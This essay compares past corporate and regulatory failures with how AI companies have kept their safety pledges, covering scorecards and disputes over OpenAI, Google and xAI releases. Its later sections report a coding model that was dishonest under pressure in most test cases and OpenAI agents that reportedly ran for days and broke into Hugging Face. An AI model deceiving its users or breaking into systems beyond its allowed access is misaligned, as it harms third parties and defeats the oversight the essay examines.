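Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it failed. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put Enron's payments to its auditor, Andersen, at about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. Consulting fees first exceeded audit fees in 1999, and in 2000 Enron paid about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and helped design some of the complicated deals that its auditors then had to judge.

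A group of deals called the Raptors illustrates what was wrong with this arrangement. Enron set up separate entities that promised to make good any losses on certain investments, so it could report those losses as covered. But the entities relied on Enron's own shares to pay. If the shares fell along with the investments, the cover would disappear, so nobody outside Enron had really taken on the risk. Andersen earned about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors.

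People at Andersen had doubts about Enron, and in February 2001 they met to discuss whether to keep it as a client. One topic was the money that Enron's chief financial officer was making from partnerships that did business with Enron. They decided to keep the client. According to documents described by Fox News (2015), they expected that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and thought they could manage the risks. The following month, Enron asked Andersen to remove Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role overseeing the account, and Andersen did so.

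Enron's directors told Senate investigators that they knew nothing of this. Their audit committee had asked Andersen about its independence every year and accepted the answer. When Senator Susan Collins asked the committee's former chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no, and added that such auditors "would not last very long".

The economics of reputation would not have predicted this failure, at least for Andersen as a whole. Enron supplied little more than half of one per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, and a scandal put the rest at risk. The magazine CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, scoffed at the idea that fees had made the firm less vigilant. He had a point about the firm, but a small group of partners in Houston handled the Enron account, and their careers depended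 heavily on it. They would bear most of the loss if Enron left, but would share any damage to Andersen's name with thousands of colleagues. An outsider who looked only at what the firm had to lose would have expected far more caution than those partners had reason to show.

Some warnings were public. Waste Management, another Andersen client, admitted in 1998 that it had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion, and in June 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of the company. Enron also published its audit and consulting fees that spring under a new disclosure rule. The February meeting and the removal of Bass became public only when investigators obtained Andersen's documents.

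In October 2001 Andersen concluded that the accounting it had recommended for Enron's Raptors broke the rules. Enron had to reduce its stated shareholder equity by $1.2 billion, and it declared bankruptcy on 2 December. Andersen's staff had meanwhile destroyed large numbers of Enron papers, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce examined in a January 2002 hearing, *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel*. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it gave up its licences to audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that by then the firm's reputation was too damaged for it to return.

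Morrison (2004), an accountant who began her career at Andersen, argues that the prosecution was unjust. She says the staff destroyed old magazines, requests for charitable donations and duplicates of old memos, and did so before the SEC subpoenaed Andersen. But Andersen's Enron team knew by 19 October that the SEC had opened an inquiry. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the jury instructions, so its ruling did not settle the motive for the shredding. Whatever that motive was, the audits were already weak before the shredding began, and their weakness is a separate matter.

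Customers eventually punished Andersen, as reputation theory predicts, but they did so all at once, and the earlier Waste Management scandal had done the firm comparatively little harm. A partner deciding in early 2001 how hard to press Enron had recently seen Andersen survive a very bad audit.

### The agencies that rated mortgage securities

John Moody began rating American railway bonds in 1909. He summarised the information available about each railway in a single symbol and sold the ratings to investors in a book. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes how the agencies' role in regulation and source of income later changed. From the 1930s, regulators wrote ratings into the rules on which bonds banks could hold, and in 1975 the SEC began to recognise certain agencies officially. In the early 1970s, the agencies stopped charging investors and started charging the companies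 that issued the bonds, partly because fast photocopiers let investors copy rating books instead of buying them.

The worst failure came more than thirty years after the incentives appeared to go wrong. An agency had little incentive to compromise its rating of an ordinary bond. The usual fee on a $200 million issue was about $80,000 to $100,000, and there were many issuers, so no single one mattered greatly.

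Structured products changed the rating business. To create one, a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool in tiers. The bottom tier takes the first losses, so the top tier is safer than the loans. Hunt explains that the bank wants the top tier to be as large as possible because investors accept the least interest on it. The bank therefore needs an agency to agree that a large share of the pool deserves the highest rating.

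Whether dividing a pool of mortgages into tiers makes the top tier safer than a single loan depends on how likely the loans are to default together. Take a pool of two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a top tier that loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the loans always default together, in which case the top tier is no safer than a single loan. A rating agency could choose an assumption between these extremes, and for new kinds of mortgage it had little history to constrain the choice.

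The rating agencies made optimistic choices. Jeon and Lovo cite research showing that in 2007 Fitch's model assumed house prices would keep rising, and that the model would have failed if they had fallen by 2%. About 60% of structured products worldwide had the top rating, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bonds. When American house prices fell, Moody's had to downgrade 36,346 tiers of these securities, many of which had originally received the top rating.

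Outsiders could see much of this beforehand. The share of top ratings and the growth of the business were both public. The three largest agencies' rating revenue rose by 17% a year from 1998 to 2005. Moody's became a separately listed company in 2000, and its market value had risen from about $4 billion to $18 billion by the end of 2005. These facts showed that the agencies' long record with ordinary bonds came from a business in which far less money depended on any one rating. They did not prove that the ratings were wrong, since a well-designed pool can produce a very safe top tier.

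The credit rating agencies had also made embarrassing mistakes about ordinary companies. All three rated Enron a sound investment until a few days before its bankruptcy. Investors kept using their ratings, partly because regulations still required them.

It is less clear that competition was to blame. One study that Jeon and Lovo review found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and less informative as Fitch grew into a serious rival. Another found that when Standard & Poor's began rating insurers, which previously only A. M. Best had done, it was stricter than A. M. Best. A new entrant trying to build a reputation may behave differently from an established agency trying not to lose business.

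The housing crash ended the boom in these ratings, but Jeon and Lovo observe that the largest agencies remained very powerful after losing much of their reputation. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. Issuers still pay for most ratings, however, and the three firms that dominated the market before the crisis continued to dominate it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

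Boeing's reputation rested on engineering. The company's founder is supposed to have found badly cut wooden ribs in his factory, walked over them until they broke, and said he would rather close down than send out such work. The company later built the 707, the 747 and large parts of the International Space Station. Airlines had been flying its 737, in successive versions, since 1968.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest official account of what followed. The staff received about 600,000 pages of records during an 18-month investigation. They describe a slow change that began in 1997, when Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, later said he had meant to change the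 culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". From 2013 to 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends.

Current and former Boeing employees told investigators that schedules and costs had gradually displaced engineering judgment. They spoke after two crashes, when it was natural to look for a story of decline, and the merger with McDonnell Douglas came fourteen years before Boeing launched the MAX. Competition from Airbus is a more immediate explanation, and its effect is easier to date.

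In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, promising that its new engines would cut fuel use by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737, and that a completely new aircraft was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

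The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the aircraft sits low, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer questioned this design, and the next year others raised the concern that a faulty reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly. Investigators concluded that Boeing either dismissed these concerns or failed to address them adequately. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition.

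#### Who checked the aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. For more than fifty years it has delegated part of this job to the manufacturers' employees, who know the product best. The FAA could not afford to replace them. The manufacturer pays these delegates, but they act on behalf of the government. The FAA expanded the system in 2005, intending to leave low-risk matters to companies and review new or critical features itself.

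For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. In an internal Boeing survey that month, 39% of the delegates said they had experienced "undue pressure". Several delegates knew of safety problems and raised them inside Boeing but never told the FAA, because no rule required it.

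Delegation alone cannot explain the failure. Other countries also delegate, and the rate of passenger deaths on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before the crashes. The arrangement seems to have worked tolerably while manufacturers had time to listen to their own specialists. It gave less protection once a rival was taking customers, because the people closest to the design could see the danger but had no power to stop the programme, and those with that power lacked some of the relevant information. The FAA did its own detailed analysis of MCAS only after the first crash.

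That crash happened on 29 October 2018, when a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push a Lion Air plane's nose down more than twenty times. All 189 people on board died. In December the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX might have another 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

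#### What the record had shown

There were grounds for concern about Boeing before either crash. Regulators grounded the 787, another new Boeing aircraft, in January 2013 after two battery fires. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, many of them over known problems that the company had failed to correct. Boeing settled the cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit over roughly the same years was more than $80 billion.

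Boeing also acted cautiously at times. In May 2017, just before delivering the first MAX, it suspended test flights because a supplier might have made defective engine parts. The delay lasted less than a week, and any fault was the supplier's. A company not committed to safety would probably have done the same, so the episode was weak evidence of how Boeing would treat a fault in its own design that would take months to fix.

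The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also thought that the industry's excellent safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. From 2010 to 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. If the committee is right, a clean record can itself cause harm, because managers take it as proof that the present level of care is enough and begin to treat further checks as waste. The FAA's internal review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS, so a regulator who counted violations would have found none.

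Pressure seems to have distorted people's judgment at Boeing, making convenient assumptions about how pilots would react look reasonable. It would be wrong to describe all this as a calculated betrayal, because no manager weighing the odds correctly would have risked such large losses to avoid the work of making MCAS use both of the aircraft's sensors. By early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. One estimate put its profit at $12 million to $15 million per MAX, so that cost equalled the profit on some 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft. Fear of losing a good reputation does little to restrain managers who don't believe their decisions put it at risk.

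Recovery has been slow. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA tightened its supervision again. It did not restore Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft until July 2026, after an eight-month review of the company's production and quality systems (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). In October it approved the largest version of the MAX after thousands of hours of test flights (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). This time the FAA inspected the factory instead of relying only on years without an accident.

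### Merck's two drugs

In the 1970s, scientists at the American drug company Merck developed ivermectin, which became an extremely profitable treatment for parasites in animals. One of them, William Campbell, thought a version of it might also work against river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic worm and spread by blackflies. Trials in Africa showed that it did. Most of the people who needed the drug could not afford it, and neither could their governments. Merck looked for a donor to buy it but found none. In October 1987 the company promised to give away as much as anyone needed for as long as they needed it, and it has kept that promise.

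People might reasonably have thought better of Merck for the gift, but it was a limited test. Merck had to pay to make and ship the tablets, and a serious side effect in people could have hurt sales of the animal version. It gave up almost no revenue, though, because these patients were never going to be customers. Even a company that cared mainly about income might have thought the goodwill worth the expense and risk.

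Much more was at stake with Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck had designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It reached the market in May 1999, a few months after its rival Celebrex, when patents on several of Merck's best-selling medicines were about to run out. In March 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients confirmed that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. It also found four to five times as many heart attacks among the patients taking Vioxx.

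Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out, because none of the patients had taken a placebo, but Merck promoted the explanation as though it were settled. In September 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration warned the company that it was playing down the heart findings. Congressional investigators later released training material that included a game called "Dodge Ball", in which sales staff practised getting past doctors' awkward questions. By 2003 Vioxx was bringing in $2.5 billion a year.

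Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its trials, this one with a placebo group, showed about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes after eighteen months of use. Merck deserves some credit for acting before any regulator ordered it to. But the trial was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and Merck had not completed one designed to settle whether the drug harmed the heart. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits.

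Merck kept sending free tablets to Africa throughout these years, so its character had not simply gone from good to bad. Someone who judged the company by its conduct with one drug would have been wrong about the other. The best predictor of its conduct was how much money was at stake, though a change in leadership makes this less certain. Roy Vagelos, the scientist who made the 1987 promise, retired in 1994, and his successor came from outside the company. In 2006, a former judge whom Merck's directors had hired to investigate cleared its senior managers, but critics pointed out that Merck had paid him. It is still disputed whether the managers concealed a danger they recognised or convinced themselves of a reassuring theory, because their public conduct would have looked much the same in both cases.

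An AI developer that gives its models to hospitals for free or pays for safety research at universities is doing something useful, but those donations don't show how it would handle an ambiguous test result on the product that funds everything else.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the programme responsible for the nuclear reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, is the usual example of an organization that maintained its safety record. Its first submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. The fleet's reactors have since operated for a combined total of more than 7,000 years, and the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident.

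That is a far longer run without an accident than any AI company will have when it makes its hardest decisions. By the rule of three, it is still compatible with about one accident every 2,300 reactor-years, or about one every 25 years in a fleet of nearly 100 reactors. How the programme works is therefore at least as interesting as the count.

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program for more than three decades. When he left in 1982, a presidential order set an eight-year term for his successors, and Congress later wrote it into law. Officers usually spend much less time in one post. A director who approves a design may well still be in charge when the reactor starts up, and is less able than most managers to leave a problem for someone else.

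The director also has the final word on whether a reactor is safe. The programme's engineers answer to him rather than to the officials who must deliver the ship on time and within budget, and its representatives in the shipyards report directly to headquarters. A shipyard can't have one of them reassigned for objecting, the way Enron had Carl Bass moved off its account.

Finally, Congress funds the programme, which has nothing to sell and no customers to lose to a rival. It still faced pressure and had ambitions of its own. The Navy wanted submarines quickly during the Cold War, and Rickover lobbied tirelessly for more nuclear ships. The absence of a profit motive is evidently not enough to prevent fatal accidents, since NASA had nothing to sell either and lost two space shuttles and their crews. The board that investigated the second loss, in 2003, compared NASA unfavourably with Naval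 Reactors and told NASA to set up a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme's schedule and costs.

The naval reactor programme's record has blemishes. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought a burst pipe was the most likely cause, but the reactor had probably shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to drive the boat to the surface. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting tens of thousands of dollars' worth of gifts from a submarine builder. In 2014 it removed dozens of sailors from its nuclear training programme for cheating on an exam. Much of the evidence about the reactors is also secret, and civilian regulators do not license them. Congressional auditors did examine the programme's land sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

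A more basic reason to be careful with this example is that nobody ever offered Naval Reactors anything like the consulting fees that Enron offered Andersen. Its engineers may be unusually principled, or they may have rarely had to choose between their principles and their careers. An outsider who only wants safe reactors doesn't need to know which, but the uncertainty makes the record weak evidence of how the same people would behave at a company whose income depended on next month's launch.

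### Comparing the five

| Case | What changed | What outsiders could see | What they learned later | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen | Consulting fees from audit clients | Waste Management penalty; Enron's fees | A client had a critical partner removed | Enron's collapse, then prosecution |
| Rating agencies | Large fees for structured products | 60% of these products rated top | Some analysts doubted their models | Falling house prices |
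| Boeing | Airbus's new aircraft | Battery fires; 2015 settlement | 39% of delegates had felt undue pressure | A second crash |
| Merck | Expiring patents and a rival painkiller | Heart attacks in the 2000 trial | How it trained sales staff | Its own later trial |
| Naval Reactors | Nothing comparable | Exam cheating; Rickover's gifts | Much remains secret | Record still holds |

In all four failures, the fear of losing customers did not stop the conduct in time. A bankruptcy, a crash in house prices, a second air disaster and a clinical trial eventually stopped it. The harm was large each time, but enough people and institutions survived to investigate it and change the rules. That might not be true if a developer's AI could cause irreversible harm.

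Visible failures often came long after the change in incentives. Bond issuers had been paying the rating agencies for more than thirty years before the mortgage crisis, and the first MAX crash came seven years after Boeing decided to launch the plane. A few years without a visible failure after an AI company takes on new investors or drops a safeguard are therefore poor evidence that the change did no harm.

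The most useful public warnings were smaller failures in a related part of the business. Andersen's audits of Waste Management and Boeing's battery problems were not directly connected to the later disasters, but they showed how each organization handled bad news when a client or a schedule was at stake. Both penalties were tiny relative to the company's income, and outsiders seem to have judged the problem by the size of the penalty. Someone following an AI developer would do better to ignore the fine and look at what the company did between learning of a fault and admitting it.

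Insiders usually knew about the problems before outsiders did. A partner at Andersen, analysts at a rating agency and engineers at Boeing raised objections, but none of them had the power to stop the work. At Naval Reactors, people with technical doubts do have that power. Outsiders can at least ask whether anyone on an AI company's safety staff has ever blocked a release and kept their job.

These patterns come almost entirely from failures, so they could mislead. Andersen's main competitors also sold consulting to companies they audited. Other American aircraft makers did about as much of their own certification; in 2018 four of them, taken together, approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Most of those audits and aircraft did not end in disaster. Suppose a warning sign appears before every failure but also in 60% of organizations that never fail. Its likelihood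 ratio is then only 1.67, and seeing it should raise a 10% estimate of failure to about 16%. To find the real figure, researchers would have to collect organizations that faced a similar temptation, including little-known ones that held firm, and count how many had shown the same sign.

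## How AI companies have scored against their safety pledges

Scorecards give a fairer sample of conduct than famous failures do, because their compilers choose the companies and the questions before scoring anyone. They then score every company on what it has done or, more often, on what it has published about its conduct.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues scored companies on their eight commitments to the White House using 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. One is whether outside experts attack a company's models to find weaknesses, and another is whether the company tries to detect insiders who might steal them. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company largely controlled its own score. Two researchers scored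 every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed much later than the others, came last with 13%. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

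Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract, with eleven companies on zero, but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which is one of the eleven in the text but has full marks in the table of scores. The same inconsistency probably explains most of the gap between 53% and the overall average of 52% that Wang and colleagues report in the published version's abstract.

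Some points were easy to get. Companies that make no audio or image models received all four points for marking such content as AI-generated, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps it from detecting some abuse.

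### What missing evidence can prove

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. Companies promised publication in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company that released no safety evaluations broke that commitment.

A company's silence about the security of its model weights is much weaker evidence, because a careful company may hide its defences from thieves. Suppose 40% of companies with strong security and 10% of those with weak security would publish enough to earn the points. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a company had strong security should then lower that estimate to 40% after finding no such disclosure.

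Finding no public sign of a bug bounty is stronger evidence that a company doesn't have one. Bug bounties reward outsiders for reporting flaws, so they attract no reports if nobody has heard of them. If 95% of companies that run one advertise it, finding no trace of one lowers the estimated chance that it exists from 50% to about 5%. Half of the sixteen companies scored zero on this commitment.

A point can also overstate how much a company has done. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024), the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman observed that a bounty could exclude many problems with a company's models and still arguably satisfy the pledge. OpenAI's bounty excluded flaws in its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues later gave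 all four companies the point for including AI systems in their bounties, although the companies may have widened the schemes by then.

OpenAI also got full marks for adversarial testing. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Under the study's rules, a press report like that could not affect the score.

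### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. They drew on company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

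The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several panellists have serious concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long called for aggressive action. A strict panel lowers every company's grade, so this matters less when comparing companies. Mistral made a complaint to Axios that would affect comparisons, arguing that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add.

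The overall grades appear below, beside the earlier scores for companies that had them.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | – | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− (0.87) |
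| xAI | – | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C may mean very little, since it missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

Grades for individual domains varied much more. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety. Anthropic led in five domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for more dangers and used a wider range of outside testers.

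The institute concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sent reassuring messages that did not match their companies' business practices or statements about proposed laws. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is the reviewers' judgment, not a measured correlation, but they had examples to support it. For example, Meta's written policy on protecting employees who raise concerns earned reasonable marks while the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

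The same problem limits the index, because the institute cannot independently verify companies' disclosures and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than it measures safety.

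Honesty can also make a company look worse. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testers had finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute told OpenAI to test earlier, but it could not make the same criticism of companies that had disclosed nothing.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

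Scorecards rarely show what a company does when its own rule conflicts with a product launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, looks for such cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes three and concludes that safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The companies' own documents support this conclusion better in some cases than in others.

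OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards required at each level. For High cybersecurity, these include safeguards against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers or works against them, before the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

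OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a system that monitored internal use but checked the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not enough to show that internal use was safe, but argued that its framework did not yet require stronger safeguards. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

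Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who said the model had completed the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy, a conclusion OpenAI based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

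OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The column describing the risk does mention High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the column listing the required safeguards, where a reader would look for the rule, contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". (Encode's founder sits on the index's panel, so these two sources of criticism are not wholly separate.)

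OpenAI also could not measure this condition well, and it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. According to its own report, US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Experts were running that work, so it does not show that the model could have carried out a long attack alone, but it does make it harder to justify confidence that the model couldn't.

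OpenAI was open about the problem and had classed the model as High as a precaution. But it announced the lenient reading in the document that introduced a model for which the strict reading would have required more. The change would have been easier to accept as a correction if the company had clarified the rule before it had a model to release.

The question returned in July, after OpenAI agents that had reportedly operated independently for days broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a lack of autonomy was no longer a plausible excuse. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about how it classified the models, but promised a technical report. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident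 does not settle the dispute about that model.

### Google and Deep Think

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a further risk assessment if a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models work longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% on the same test.

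According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run more safety evaluations and that their results supported the launch.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro and said that the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first reply, although Google did build 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% in its ordinary thinking mode, so the higher score did not come only from giving the old model more time.

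Google may nevertheless have followed its rule. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the safety summary released with that model, describes a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think and found that it had not reached any critical level of dangerous ability. If Google finished this evaluation before the launch on 12 February, it assessed the risk in time and published the results late, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. For a week, the only evaluation they could read was of an older model.

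In April Google revised its framework to add "material capability change assessments", which help decide when an update has gained enough ability to matter (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). This could prevent a similar argument about whether a model has changed enough, but outsiders would still need to know when Google did the assessment.

### xAI and its honesty threshold

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework in which it pledged to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The limit was lenient, and outsiders could check it. About a week later the company released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

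In the same document, xAI said the result raised no serious concern because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Gallagher takes this to mean that xAI thought the limit did not apply, but the document never mentions the limit. It does mention that people can use the model for general chat, which is why xAI ran the honesty test. A later version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), repeats the limit without exempting coding models.

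Gallagher writes that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because the agent takes actions. Even without that argument, this is the clearest breach of the three, because xAI had committed to a number. A company with a vaguer policy could have released the same model without anyone being able to prove it had broken a rule, so counting proven breaches tends to penalise companies that make precise promises.

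Later models came closer to the limit. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking and calls it an honesty rate, though it is presumably the dishonesty rate. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate for Grok 4 Fast of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. The limit may have pushed xAI to make its models more honest, but if so, the improvement did not extend to every way of using them.

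### Did earlier scores predict later conduct?

Only four companies appear in both the White House study and the 2026 index. OpenAI and Anthropic swapped first and second place, while Google stayed third and Meta fourth. Shuffling four companies at random would produce an order at least this similar about one time in six, so the similarity is only weak evidence of consistency.

The index has also been fairly stable from one edition to the next. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 the top three kept their order, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Much of this stability comes from the institute keeping 35 of its indicators and most of its panel, and from the fact that a policy a company published last year usually still exists.

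Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. xAI's fall could reflect less disclosure, new indicators or worse conduct. The company did not answer the survey this time, though it had for every earlier edition. The institute had also added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors.

The disputes are a better test of whether scores predict conduct, and a high score was little sign that a company would avoid them. OpenAI and Google ranked in the top three on both scorecards, and both were in disputes over their own rules in February 2026. Wang and colleagues had given Google six of the seven points for public reporting at the end of 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that by April 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document. xAI had lower grades and the clearest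 breach, as one would expect if the index predicted conduct. But xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before the Winter 2025 edition, so its grade in that edition could not have predicted the breach.

Earlier lapses of the same kind might be more useful than an overall score. Google's missing document came ten months before the argument about Deep Think. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing safety tests, according to Fortune (2025), and exceeded its own honesty limit the next month. The Midas Project had found in February 2025 that xAI had not kept every part of its Seoul promise. That finding did little to distinguish xAI, because most signatories had also fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

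There is too little data to show whether scores predict conduct. Gallagher describes launches that caused disputes but does not count the launches in which the same companies followed their rules, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety frameworks, so they have fewer rules to break. The two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, both disclosed break-ins by their models in July 2026, but lower-ranked companies may have tested less.

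### Paperwork and costly tests

Most points on both scorecards reward conduct that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy, answering questions or meeting a deadline. Publishing a safety framework also requires little sacrifice, so a company earns little trust by keeping a promise to publish one, and breaking that promise is a worse sign than breaking a more demanding one. Twenty companies had promised a framework, but ten months after the Seoul deadline METR counted only twelve companies with published ones.

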